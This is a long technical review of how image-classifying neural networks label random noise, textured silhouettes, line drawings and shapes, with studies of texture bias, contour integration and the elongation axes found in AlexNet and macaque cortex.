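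They then gave a million patterns to each of seven ImageNet networks and counted the classes each network never used. For ResNet-152, this number is described in the text as "almost half" of the classes, but it is 564 in the table, which is more than half and leaves 436 labels in use. ResNet-101 used 461 labels, MNASNet 78, VGG-19 six and DenseNet-201 two, while GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet each gave all million patterns the same label. The effective number of labels can't exceed the number in use, so it is exactly 1 for GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet and at most 2 for DenseNet-201.

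Borji and Lin suggest that a million patterns are too few to reach every class. More patterns would doubtless produce some of the missing labels, but the distribution would still be very uneven. If a label never appears in a million independent trials, its true share is, with 95% confidence, below about three in a million, whereas an even share would be a thousand in a million. The averages also bore little resemblance to ImageNet's classes. When used as templates to classify the validation photographs, ResNet-152's averages were right 0.18% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing, and the other networks' averages did worse.

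This experiment is hard to compare with the four-network tally because its patterns were small and weren't pure white noise. They were 32 × 32 pixels, while the networks had learned from photographs at 224 × 224. A ResNet shrinks a picture 32-fold in each direction before its final averaging, so it averages over 49 positions for a full-sized picture but only one for a 32 × 32 pattern. Borji and Lin built the patterns from random mixtures of striped wavelets, weighted to resemble small photographs, so the patterns contained faint blobs and edges. Both differences could make the labels more varied, which may be why the two ResNets used so many. But DenseNet-201 used only two labels for the same kind of pattern at the same size.

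### Photographs buried in noise

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) tested both people and networks on real photographs with added noise, rather than on noise alone. They turned the photographs grey, reduced their contrast to 30% and added *uniform noise*, which shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount up to a set limit, the noise width. Five people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 everyday categories, such as "dog", "bottle" or "keyboard". Three ImageNet networks classified the pictures into the same 16 categories.

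Moderate noise reduced the networks' accuracy far more than people's. At a noise width of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, human accuracy fell from 80.5% to 75.1%, VGG-16's from 89.9% to 44.0%, and AlexNet's from 70.0% to 19.3%. At a width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92.3% of the pictures and GoogLeNet for 85.7%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. From a width of 0.6 upwards, AlexNet and GoogLeNet answered "bottle" almost every time, so their effective number of labels was close to 1. People's answers stayed spread fairly evenly over all 16 categories.

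Someone who saw nothing in the noise and clicked at random would also produce an even spread, so the spread doesn't prove that people saw sixteen kinds of thing. The instructions were to guess when unsure, though people could also let the time run out, which they did in 1.2% of trials.

The results could not include the carpets and chain mail of the other test, because the 16 categories contain none of those labels. In their larger follow-up, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) explain that they discarded the probabilities of all ImageNet labels outside the 16 categories and added up the rest within each category. A network could have given nearly all its probability to "doormat" and still been counted as answering "bottle".

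Summing label probabilities into broader categories can also affect the answer. Over a hundred ImageNet labels count towards "dog", so a network that gave every label nearly the same probability would answer "dog". This might explain VGG-16's answers, but it cannot explain why AlexNet and GoogLeNet answered "bottle". Only a handful of labels count towards "bottle", so their average probability must be well above that of the dog labels for "bottle" to win. Class frequency does not explain the answers either, because the networks' most frequent answers did not match the categories' shares of the ImageNet training set.

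In the follow-up, Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether the narrow range of answers comes only from always taking the top category. Drawing answers at random from softened probabilities widened the range but greatly reduced accuracy.

### Woven and gridded winners

Chain mail, prayer rugs, doormats and window screens obviously resemble one another, and one explanation for the noise labels is that noise looks like such things. This assumes that the labels classifiers give to noise really do form a group of similar classes, and that noise resembles those classes more than it resembles others.

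The four-network tally supports the first premise well. All four top labels name things with a woven or gridded surface, as do several runners-up, including "jean" and "dishrag". Even if as many as 100 of the 1,000 labels fitted that description, four networks choosing labels at random would all pick one of them only once in 10,000 times. The calculation somewhat overstates the support for the premise, because the description came after the results. "Kite" and "envelope" from Inception-v4 don't fit it, and neither do the single "goose" and the few nematodes.

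The second premise is less certain. White noise has no grid or weave, but like a close-up of a doormat, it has fine contrast across the whole frame and no outline. Those similarities may be enough for a network to classify the two alike. Geirhos and colleagues suggested in 2017 that networks might treat noise as part of an object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the picture. They did not test this idea.

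If a network does respond to noise as a kind of surface, changing the character of the noise should change the label. Noise can vary in its *spectrum*, the balance between fine and coarse detail. White noise has the same strength at every scale, while photographs have much more coarse detail than fine. The 2018 experiments included *phase noise*, which is made by breaking a photograph down into waves and randomly shifting their positions without changing their strengths. At full strength, this destroys the picture's arrangement but keeps its balance of fine and coarse detail. Geirhos and colleagues found that ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture "bottle" under strong uniform noise, and "dog" or "bird" under phase noise.

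The label changed with the noise, as the texture account predicts. The new labels are harder to interpret. Dogs and birds have more ImageNet labels than any of the other 14 categories, so summing the probabilities within each category may have favoured them. Weaker phase noise also leaves some of the original object visible.

Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, added faint noise patterns to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing no pixel by more than 5% of the brightness range. They used 1,000 patterns of parallel bands, called Gabor noise, and 1,000 patterns of white noise. The table gives the share of photographs whose label changed under the median pattern.

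| Network | White noise | Striped noise |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 13.2% | 34.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| VGG-19 | 21.0% | 55.5% |

Noise of the same maximum strength can therefore have very different effects depending on its arrangement, which suggests that networks respond to more than a loss of information. Co and colleagues point out that the filters in a network's early layers often look like Gabor patterns, so stripes may activate them directly. They counted how often labels changed but did not report the new labels, so their experiment can't show whether stripes lead networks to choose labels such as "zebra" or "radiator".

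### A default answer

*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* proposes a different explanation, in which the network starts from "base classes" that contain only basic shapes, such as grids and squares, and stays with one of them when a picture provides no further information. This explanation attributes the label "doormat" to noise being uninformative, whereas the texture view attributes it to noise resembling a doormat. The paper reports no test that separates the two, but a simple one would be to classify a plain grey picture. Such a picture is as uninformative as noise but has no texture, so the base-class hypothesis predicts the same label for both.

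The hypothesis also doesn't fit well with the paper's own results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Four networks trained on it labeled almost all of 100 noise images as cats or birds. The paper's explanation is that cats and birds vary so much in shape and posture that the networks use these classes for images that don't fit elsewhere. The fallback would then be the most varied class in one collection and the simplest in the other. Both explanations could be true, but together they would fit almost any result.

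A *default class* here means a label that a given network returns for most inputs without recognisable content. "Chain mail" is clearly the default for BN-Inception on Gaussian noise. To be a default class in general, it would have to persist across other kinds of empty picture, and evidence from other networks suggests that it might not. ResNet-152's most common label changed with the type of noise. In Borji and Lin's experiment with handwritten digits, the network labeled most noise images "8", but it labeled the average of those images "2". Because the average covers so much of the noise, it must be close to plain grey.

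In *What do CNN neurons learn*, Dai (2020) found that a CIFAR-10 network labeled nearly all random noise "bird". The noise produced a substantial response in the network's features, and that response led to the label. Dai had first guessed the most direct mechanism for a default label, that noise activates none of the features and so leaves the constants $b_k$ in the logits to decide. But "bird" did not have the largest constant, and the weighted sum of the features, $w_k \cdot h$, was not small. Dai leaves open why the response favored "bird", but found that, of the ten classes, birds had average features closest to those of noise.

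Dai's two-class networks seem closer to having a true default label. One network trained only on cats and dogs labeled all the noise "cat", along with 93.1% of ships, 91.9% of planes and 85.7% of frogs. "Cat" seems to have served as the label for anything that isn't a dog. The content of the picture still had some influence, since the network labeled 72.5% of horses "dog".

### Accidents of training

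The remaining explanation is that chance determines which label wins. Training starts from random weights, and a second run with different random weights might settle on a different label. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi proved in *Initial Guessing Bias* (2023) that an untrained network can assign every input to the same class. Whether this happens depends on how the data is preprocessed and on the network's design, including its depth and activation functions. Since the starting weights are drawn without regard to class, chance must decide which class gets the inputs. A classifier's preference for one label could begin this way, but training changes the weights a great deal, and the proof doesn't show that the preference survives.

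In the ImageNet tally, the most common label differed between the four networks even though they shared training data, which suggests that something besides the data affects the labels. But the networks also differed in design, so the tally can't separate the effects of design from those of a particular training run.

Retraining would separate them, and Dai did retrain on CIFAR-10. With new random weights the network still labeled noise "bird", and so did other designs, including VGG-16. Dai concluded that the answer probably comes from the dataset. The four CIFAR-10 networks in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* complicate that conclusion:

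| Network | Cat | Bird |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet40 | 100% | 0% |
| PyramidNet110 | 95% | 5% |
| DiaResNet164 | 77% | 23% |
| ResNet56 | 0% | 100% |

Three of these networks give a label other than Dai's "bird", but all of their labels fall within the same two classes. Dai's original network, one retrained copy and VGG-16 bring the total to seven networks. If each had picked one of the ten classes at random, all seven would have stayed within a single pair of classes about once in 1,800 times, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the pattern.

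The labels that digit networks give to noise also overlap only partly. Borji and Lin's network labeled most noise "8", and *Models of Computational Profiles* (2021) reports that a separately trained network assigned many more random-pixel images to "6" and "8" than to some other digits. The paper notes that its method of generating the images may have contributed to this imbalance.

The most likely account combines two of the explanations. The training photographs determine a small group of labels whose features noise activates, such as woven surfaces in ImageNet or cats and birds in CIFAR-10, and the design or the training run determines which of them comes first. For ImageNet, the role of the design or training run is still a guess, because nobody appears to have trained one design several times from fresh random weights and compared the labels it gives to noise.

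### Newer networks

Work on newer networks has mostly used noise on top of photographs. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) analysed answers from the 2018 experiments and from 15 more recent networks, including vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches. People's errors were spread thinly over many pairs of categories. Some confusions were lopsided, meaning that pictures from one category were mistaken for another but not the reverse. Every family of newer networks had fewer of these lopsided confusions than people did, but the ones they had were stronger.

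The classifiers put these images in more than one category. For ResNet-152, for example, the most common categories were "dog" and "keyboard" under one level of uniform noise, and "bottle", "chair" and "clock" when a filter removed coarse detail. The analysis understates how strongly classifiers can favour one category, because Caglar and colleagues left out 40 of 1,650 sets of answers, and in those 40 nearly every picture got the same category.

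In networks trained on photographs with a single distortion or a mixture of noises, the most common wrong category accounted for about 15% of errors, compared with 18% for people and 41% to 45% for standard networks. The bias towards a few labels is evidently not built into the networks' design, and training on degraded pictures can remove much of it.

Caglar and colleagues also tested three networks on all 1,000 ImageNet labels, using photographs with strong Gaussian noise. They computed the effective number of wrong labels separately for each true class and got 24.3 for ResNet-50, 18.0 for ConvNeXt-V2 and 15.7 for the transformer ViT-B/16. These figures aren't comparable with the 1.05 for pure noise, and the number of errors per class keeps them low, since a class with 24 errors can have at most 24 different wrong labels. More usefully, the test showed that the wrong labels differed between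 classes and did not converge on a common label. ViT-B/16 still labelled about half the photographs correctly at this noise level, so enough of each object remained visible to influence which wrong labels it chose.

A classifier can give many noisy images the same label even if it wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels. CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, and *Uniformity First* (2025) reports that one version of it assigned around 20% of noisy ImageNet photographs to a single class, about 200 times the share that class would get if the labels were spread evenly. The paper attributes this to noise moving the features of many different pictures into the region belonging to one label. *Mint* (2025) measured a related effect on small photographs in 100 classes. As the corruption grew stronger, CLIP's features for different pictures became more alike, whether or not the pictures showed the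 same kind of thing. Across 76 settings, the loss of separation between classes closely tracked the fall in accuracy.

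## Texture and outline as sources of a mistaken label

Random noise has texture but no outline, whereas ink blots and silhouettes of the Moon are flat black, so their only structure is the edge. It helps to know how much of a shape affects an ImageNet network's label before asking which shapes lead to which labels.

Both the parts of a shape and the whole can affect a classifier's label. *Local contour* is the course of a short stretch of edge, such as the curve of a hammer's claw. *Global shape* is the arrangement of the entire figure. For example, people recognise a bear's heavy body on four legs, with a head at one end, even if somebody redraws the edges as straight lines. *Texture* is the pattern of a surface, such as the cracked grey of elephant skin.

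An ordinary photograph of an elephant shows its skin, edges and proportions, which all support the same label. High accuracy on photographs therefore can't show which of these cues a network uses. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues separated the cues in five experiments with two ImageNet networks, AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19. All the objects belonged to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a correct label was always available, and people could easily name the intact objects.

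### Airplanes in otter fur

In the first experiment, Baker and colleagues filled each of 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of manufactured objects, with the surface of something else. A teapot had the dimples of a golf ball, a camel had zebra stripes and an airplane had otter fur. VGG-19's top label matched the shape in 5 cases, the surface in 4 and neither in the other 31. VGG-19 labeled the airplane "hatchet", followed by "nail" and "hook", and assigned the airplane label a probability of 0.0002%, 1/500 of what an even split across ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give.

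So it would be wrong to think that VGG-19 simply ignored the shape and named the texture. Comparing only the two relevant labels for each picture, the researchers found that the balance depended on what kind of thing the silhouette showed:

| Silhouette | Average rank of the shape's label | Average rank of the texture's label | Pictures where the shape's label was more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
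| Manufactured object | 87 | 250 | 14 of 20 |
| Animal | 331 | 65 | 3 of 20 |

Baker and colleagues consider several reasons why networks recognize manufactured objects from their outlines better than they recognize animals. Sofas come in many fabrics while leopards nearly always have spots, so training may teach a network to rely less on surface texture for manufactured objects. Animals also bend, so their outlines vary from one photograph to the next. Or the network may use only small pieces of outline, which often identify a tool but are less useful for animals because most have rather similar legs and backs. The label list may also contribute, since it divides animals more finely than manufactured objects, and an animal shape can therefore fit more labels.

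The silhouettes also lacked a background, which networks can use to classify an image. Baker and colleagues cite work by Zhu, Xie and Yuille, who removed the object from each photograph and found that networks still classified the remaining background better than chance. The missing sky could explain some of VGG-19's difficulty with the airplane.

### Glass animals and line drawings

In the second experiment, both networks' top labels were wrong for all 20 photographs of glass figurines. VGG-19 labeled a goose "web site", an otter "oxygen mask", a polar bear "can opener" and a fox "chain". Other common labels, such as "goblet", "vase" and "hourglass", fit the material much better than the figure. The top five labels for a glass peacock included both "water jug" and "pitcher".

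VGG-19's top five labels included the correct one for a great white shark and a grand piano. "Grand piano" got 20.6%, second to "radio telescope" at 53.1%. The piano results are mixed evidence that the network recognized shape. It still did well when the researchers covered or blurred the keys, but it failed on five more glass pianos with almost the same overall shape.

The glass tiger's top label was "Egyptian cat", but the glass elephant got the same label with a higher probability, so the tiger's resemblance to a cat may not explain its label. Similarly, a label that suits an ink blot is weak evidence that the network responded to the resemblance if other blots that look nothing like it get the same label.

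Line drawings remove the misleading surface, but neither VGG-19's nor AlexNet's top label was correct for any of 40 outlines. VGG-19 had an acceptable label in its top five for two of them, a beer bottle and a coffee mug, and AlexNet for one. VGG-19 kept returning the same few labels, with "envelope" as its first or second choice for 14 drawings and "corkscrew" for 10. Baker and colleagues suggest that the drawings resemble photographs of white envelopes with dark writing, but they have no explanation for the "corkscrew" label.

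The network also labeled some drawings "hook", "safety pin" or "syringe". It may have treated the drawn line as a thin object, whereas people treat a closed line as the edge of something solid. This can't be the whole explanation, because the correct labels for drawings of a trombone and a tandem bicycle, though outside the top five, still got more probability than an even split across all labels would give them.

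It is hard to say exactly how little shape information the classifiers use. The correct label ranked about 163rd on average for the figurines and 328th for the outlines. Both results are poor, but a random ordering would give an average of about 500. Some of these labels may rank high for any figurine or drawing, whatever it depicts. To check this, the researchers compared the correct label's probability with the average for 19 other objects in the same group. The correct label's probability was higher for 22 of the 40 outlines, which they treated as chance level.

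That check is probably too strict. Softmax probabilities are very uneven, and one large value raises the average, so a label chosen at random should have an above-average probability less than half the time. The outline may therefore have a slight effect on the logits, though one too weak to determine the predicted label.

### What networks do with plain silhouettes

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck had published a more favourable result in 2016. According to Baker and colleagues, the networks in that study classified coloured drawings of everyday objects with 80% to 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell to around 70% without colour and to around 40% when only a black silhouette remained. A network could hardly reach 40% without any information about shape. Kubilius and colleagues also found that deeper networks tended to do better on tasks where shape mattered, and they judged the networks' representations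 of shape to be reasonably similar to people's.

Baker and colleagues repeated the test with their own silhouettes, this time filled with black, and got largely the same result. The table lists this result with those of their earlier experiments.

| Pictures | VGG-19: correct top label | VGG-19: correct label in top five | AlexNet: correct label in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 silhouettes with another object's surface | 5 | 8 | not tested |
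| 20 glass figurines | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 40 line drawings | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 40 black silhouettes | 12 | 20 | 15 |

Both groups of researchers therefore agree that networks recognise many silhouettes, but they disagree about what the networks use to do it. Outlines traced from the same 40 silhouettes gave only three correct answers, so the shape of the edge is not enough by itself. It also seems to matter that the edge separates a dark area from a light one and that no other edges interfere with it.

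Colour also affects the label, independently of shape. Correct answers fell from 20 to 7 when the figures were white on black, and to 9 when they were red on white. A red cannon had "fire engine" among its top five labels. Baker and colleagues point out that objects photographed against a bright light look almost black, so training photographs may include something like black silhouettes but few red ones. Ink blots are usually black too, so an experimenter should check that a blot keeps its label in other colours before attributing the label to shape.

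Some of the wrong labels suggest which features the networks use. VGG-19 labeled a porcupine "bald eagle", possibly because quills along an edge look like feathers. An electric guitar was labeled "shovel", "hatchet" and "assault rifle". For a bear drawn with mostly straight edges, the top labels included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", though people recognized the bear immediately. Unlike a real bear, a warplane has many straight edges, so a network that used short pieces of edge and ignored how they were arranged would make this mistake.

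### Scrambled figures and serrated edges

Baker and colleagues tested this idea with six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They made one version by cutting up each figure and rearranging the parts, which kept most of the local contour but destroyed the global shape. They made the other by keeping the figure whole and adding small saw teeth along its edge. Ten people saw each version.

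| Version | Correct label in VGG-19's top five | People's accuracy after one second |
|---|---|---|
| Original silhouette | 6 of 6 | 97% (on 24 other intact silhouettes) |
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 28% |
| Serrated edge | 0 of 6 | 92% |

Rearranging the parts removed only "shirt" from the top five labels, and "sweatshirt" remained. According to the paper's abstract, the labels stayed the same. That slightly overstates the result, because the correct label's average probability was 2.26 times higher for the originals. Either the arrangement had some influence or the cuts damaged some of the local contour, and the researchers accept that the cuts did some damage.

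Serration did far more harm. The correct label was on average 59 times as probable for the original as for the serrated version, and its average rank fell to 96th. VGG-19 often chose poodles, curly-coated retrievers and Scotch terriers instead, presumably because a jagged edge looks like curly fur. Texture and local contour are hard to tell apart at this scale, so some of the harm may come from the network treating the saw teeth as texture.

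This is strong evidence that a network can still label a picture correctly when the figure is lost. But six pictures and one network are too few to support the paper's broader conclusion that such networks "do not appear to represent global shape at all". A network's features could contain information about shape that stronger cues outweigh when the network picks a label, a possibility the researchers themselves raise and call the latency problem. The experiments mostly measure labels and their probabilities, so they are better evidence of what determines the label than of what else the features contain.

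Newer networks may be just as sensitive to edges, as ConvNeXt Large's change of label for the lightly blurred Moon suggests.

### The texture hypothesis

In the same year, Geirhos, Bethge and colleagues argued for the *texture hypothesis* in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). It holds that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the family that includes AlexNet and VGG-19, rely more on surface texture than on global shape to recognise objects. Part of the argument was that models effectively limited to small patches of a picture could still recognise ImageNet's objects, so texture could in principle be enough to pass the ImageNet test. This doesn't show what an unrestricted network uses.

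Researchers made pictures in which outline and texture conflicted. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes a cat's silhouette filled with elephant skin, a bear made of aluminium cans and an airplane filled with clock faces. People labeled hundreds of such pictures by shape almost every time, while four networks tended to label them by texture, as an elephant, a can or a clock. Classifying by texture more than by outline is called *texture bias*.

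The bias depends on the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues also repainted ImageNet's photographs in the styles of paintings, so that surface pattern no longer indicated the class. A network trained on these pictures classified by shape much more often. The original result is therefore best read as a finding about networks trained on ordinary photographs, where texture reliably indicates the class.

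More recent networks also appear less one-sided in their use of texture and shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used computer models of objects to make 120,000 pictures with substituted textures, from many viewpoints. Its main purpose was to test cues that a flat silhouette lacks, such as shading and the shadows an object casts on itself. When only the outline showed the shape, five top-performing networks classified the object correctly by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%.

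The paper reports that 44% of the networks' answers that matched either texture or shape matched texture (27 out of 62), a share it calls texture bias. These five networks therefore followed shape slightly more often, whereas the 2018 networks mostly followed texture. The two studies used different pictures, which may explain some of the difference.

People in the 2026 study identified the shape correctly in 87% of trials. The comparison was uneven, because people knew in advance whether to report shape or texture and the networks had no such instruction. But *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports that the networks' correct answers for shape and texture together came to only 61%, so even a network credited for naming either one would do worse than people naming the shape.

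In the remaining 39% of trials, the network's answer matched neither cue, and the texture-bias percentage omits these trials. In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, VGG-19's answer matched neither cue 31 times out of 40. Such trials are the closest comparison for an ink blot, which has no right answer by shape or texture. Even an accurate measure of a network's texture bias is therefore a poor guide to how it will label blots.

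### More than 200 networks

AlexNet dates from 2012 and VGG-19 from 2014, so their failures could be limited to early designs. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He of New York University and colleagues published a much broader comparison in the journal *iScience*. They tested people and more than 200 networks with widely varying designs and training, according to the Swiss report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, 2026).

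The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories in several ways:

- Black silhouettes kept the outline and removed everything inside it.
- Isolated textures, such as fur, had no recognisable contour.
- Tiled pictures filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept the internal detail but destroyed the usual outline.

No network fully reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions. When recognition depended on the silhouette alone, the networks consistently did worse than people. This weakness evidently extends beyond a few old designs. It is still a much milder failing than having no sensitivity to global shape, since a network could recognise many silhouettes and still do worse than people.

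Press coverage concentrated on one strange answer, "crossword puzzle", which is one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) says that AI suddenly interprets cats as a "crossword puzzle", while Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle* connects the label with manipulated pictures in general. The altered pictures could plausibly lead to this label in at least two ways. Rows of small cats form a grid, and a black silhouette on white has a crossword's colours.

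A grid of cats shares a layout with a crossword, so if the layout caused the crossword label, the classifier would be responding to structure in the picture, though not to the shape of a cat. If the cause were the black-on-white coloring, the label should also appear for silhouettes of cars and chairs. To decide between these explanations, researchers could check whether tiled cars get the same label and whether it disappears when the cats are scattered irregularly.

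### Joining fragments into a figure

To use a global shape, a network has to combine edges that are far apart. One step towards this is *contour integration*, which groups aligned pieces of edge into a longer line. If short dashes are scattered over a page and a few line up along a curve, people see the curve. No single dash is enough to identify the curve, so a detector that processes small patches separately can't find it.

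Doshi (2025), in *PLOS Computational Biology*, found that standard *feedforward* networks, which pass information in one direction from the pixels to the label, don't integrate contours in this way when trained to recognise objects. They can learn to do it with further training on the task. This suggests that the usual training on labeled photographs does little to develop the ability, even though the networks' design allows it.

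In 2018, Baker and colleagues suspected that such networks could not learn to classify by global shape alone, even with training designed for it. Doshi's result makes that less likely, but does not refute it. Recognizing a camel by its shape takes more than joining dashes into a curve, because a camel consists of several curves in a particular arrangement.

A network's design may still affect how well it uses shape. Baker and colleagues tested AlexNet and VGG-19, which pass each layer's output only to the next layer. Tests with degraded silhouettes suggest that such networks cannot combine shape across a whole figure, while networks with shortcuts between layers (such as ResNets) or with feedback loops are weakly sensitive to overall shape. If so, AlexNet and VGG-19 were especially likely to fail.

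In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) study the question in a much larger sample of 50 people and 1,038 networks. The task is to recognise objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels. People begin with highly fragmented black-and-white versions. A short piece of a banana's edge could belong to almost anything, so a person or network that names the object has probably combined several pieces.

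Even a network that joins edges well might not register how an object's parts are arranged. Psychologists call the ability to integrate parts into a coherent whole *configural processing*. In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open question whether any current design has this ability in a human-like form, and they introduce a new measure to find out. A texture-bias score can't settle the question, because a network could prefer shape to texture every time and still recognise a hammer only by its claw.

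### Labels without a whole figure

A network can label an ink blot from a small part of its edge or from its flat black surface, without representing the whole blot. One curved projection might be enough to produce "hook, claw", the label that MetaMind's system gave to two of the imitation Rorschach blots. A person who reported a claw might be looking at the same projection, but a person who reported a bat would usually mean the entire blot, with a body in the middle and a wing on each side.

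A pareidolia-like label is supposed to disappear when an experimenter scrambles the arrangement that prompted it, but a label that remains may still depend on smaller structure in the picture. VGG-19 kept "camel" in its top five for a scrambled camel because the label followed from structure on a smaller scale than the scrambling disturbed. A second test, such as serrating the edge, can distinguish such a label from one produced by forced choice. If "hook, claw" remains after scrambling but disappears after serration, it probably depends on a fragment of contour. If it remains after both, a default class or the colour of the ink becomes more likely, and inverting the colours can help to separate those.

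A network might also respond to local contour in a way that looks like sensitivity to the whole figure. Baker and colleagues suspect that these networks may generally be unable to access even a figure's ratio of length to width. But a long, thin figure usually has long, nearly parallel edges, and a network could respond to a stretch of those edges without registering how long the figure is. If elongated blots turn out to attract particular labels, an experimenter would still have to rule out this simpler explanation before concluding that the network registers elongation.

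## Elongation, bilateral symmetry and central mass

VGG-19 could still label a camel after Baker and colleagues had rearranged its parts, so it is doubtful that such a network detects how a whole figure is laid out. But some properties of a whole figure can be computed from the pixels with a few lines of code. Elongation, mirror symmetry and the amount of dark area near the centre are three such *layout cues* that matter for abstract pictures. A folded ink blot is nearly symmetric and has most of its ink in the middle of the card, so these cues could plausibly push a classifier towards a label such as "mask".

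The evidence for this is indirect. Researchers have looked for these cues in monkey brains, in network features and in the way photographers compose pictures, but have rarely recorded which ImageNet labels go with them.

### Long shapes and spiky shapes

The obvious measure of elongation is the *aspect ratio*, a shape's longest side divided by its shortest. *SPARCNN* (2017) describes an object detector that stores the average ratio for each class (a little over 2 for bottles) and adds 0.02 to a candidate object's probability if its ratio lies within one standard deviation of that average. The adjustment is small because proportions vary within a class. For example, a kneeling person can be as wide as they are tall.

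Studies of the brain often use "aspect ratio" for a different measure. *Mapping object space dimensions* (Kidder, Quek and Grootswagers, 2025) defines it as $P^2/(4\pi A)$, where $P$ is the shape's perimeter and $A$ is its area. A disc has the lowest possible value, 1. The table compares the two measures for some simple shapes.

| Shape | Longest side ÷ shortest side | $P^2/(4\pi A)$ |
|---|---|---|
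| Disc | 1 | 1.00 |
| Square | 1 | 1.27 |
| Rectangle, 4 by 1 | 4 | 1.99 |
| Disc with fine saw teeth at 45° | 1 | 2.00 |
| Rectangle, 8 by 1 | 8 | 3.22 |
| Five-pointed star | 1.05 | 3.74 |

The second measure of elongation captures how much edge a shape has for its area. A star therefore scores higher than a rectangle eight times as long as it is wide, and a disc with saw teeth scores as high as a 4-by-1 rectangle. Researchers often call shapes with high values *spiky* and those with low values *stubby*, which describes them better than "elongated" does.

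Many ImageNet classes are long and thin, including "nail", "flute", "matchstick", "screwdriver", "syringe" and "nematode". The list also has 17 snakes, but a coiled snake looks round in a photograph, so a long object doesn't always produce a long shape. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that the contest's organisers had people rate all 1,000 classes for real-world size, whether the object can deform, and how textured it is. The ratings did not cover elongation or symmetry, so any list of "elongated classes" depends on the judgement of whoever compiles it.

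Training may also weaken elongation as a cue. Training programs usually take random rectangular crops of each photograph and stretch or squeeze them into squares. *Do CNNs Encode Data Augmentations?* (2020) points out that this exposes the network to objects in a range of proportions. With the default settings of PyTorch, a common toolkit, the crops range from 3:4 to 4:3, so the proportions of the same teapot can differ by a factor of almost 1.8 between two crops. Both crops have the same label, so the network should learn to tolerate moderate changes in proportion, but this doesn't train it to treat a 4-to-1 shape like a round one.

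### An axis in AlexNet and in monkeys

The best evidence that an ImageNet network registers anything like elongation comes from neuroscience. In 2020 Pinglei Bao, Doris Tsao and colleagues published *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, a study of the part of a macaque's brain that handles object recognition. Researchers already knew of patches there that respond to faces or to bodies, but large areas had no known speciality. To describe objects in general, Bao and colleagues took their coordinates from AlexNet:

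1. They prepared 1,224 images, showing 51 objects from 24 viewpoints each.
2. They ran every image through AlexNet and recorded the responses of fc6, a layer of 4,096 units that comes two layers before the logits.
3. They applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which these lists of 4,096 numbers differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.
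4. They looked at the images with the highest and lowest values on each axis.

The first axis ran from spiky to stubby objects, and the second ran roughly from animate to inanimate ones. Fifty axes accounted for 85% of the variation, so the first two give only a coarse description.

The coarse description fitted the monkey recordings well, with cells falling into four networks of patches, one for each quadrant of the plane formed by the two axes. One network preferred faces, which are stubby and animate, and another preferred bodies, which are spiky and animate. The researchers found a third by stimulating one patch electrically and scanning for activity elsewhere. It preferred spiky inanimate objects, and its responses followed the logarithm of an object's aspect ratio. The remaining quadrant was for stubby inanimate objects such as cups, and the researchers then found patches that preferred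 them. In Caltech Magazine's *Object Lesson*, Bao says this was, to his knowledge, the first time a deep network had correctly predicted an unknown feature of the brain.

The four networks appeared again when the monkeys viewed silhouettes, and again when they viewed "fake objects", shapes that AlexNet placed in the correct quadrant although they depicted nothing. The fake objects in the face quadrant didn't look like faces. Both the monkeys' cells and AlexNet's features can therefore sort shapes by spikiness even when the shapes don't resemble objects.

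This weakens Baker and colleagues' suspicion that such networks cannot detect even a figure's proportions, but doesn't refute it, because an axis of spikiness could reflect the amount of edge, which a network can add up from small patches.

A spikiness axis in the features also doesn't show that spikiness affects the label. Principal component analysis finds whatever varies most among the chosen images, whether or not later layers use it. If spikiness shifts the logits for "nail" and "teapot" equally, the shifts cancel in the softmax and favor neither label. One could test for an effect by shifting a blot's fc6 features along the axis in small steps and recording which of the 1,000 logits rise.

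### Later challenges to the axis

The axes depend on the images used to compute them. When Bao and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,593 other images, the second axis separated curved shapes from rectilinear ones and no longer clearly separated animate things from inanimate ones. The first axis changed less and also appeared in other network designs.

A more serious objection is that all the faces in the original images were stubby and most of the bodies were spiky. A brain area that responded to faces would then seem to prefer stubby shapes. Kidder and colleagues report that Yargholi and Op de Beeck raised this objection in 2023. Yargholi and Op de Beeck made a new set in which faces, bodies, manufactured objects and natural objects each came in stubby and spiky versions. In human brain scans, the areas that process objects responded strongly to category and animacy but only weakly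 to aspect ratio. Early visual areas, which respond to simple local features, carried more information about aspect ratio.

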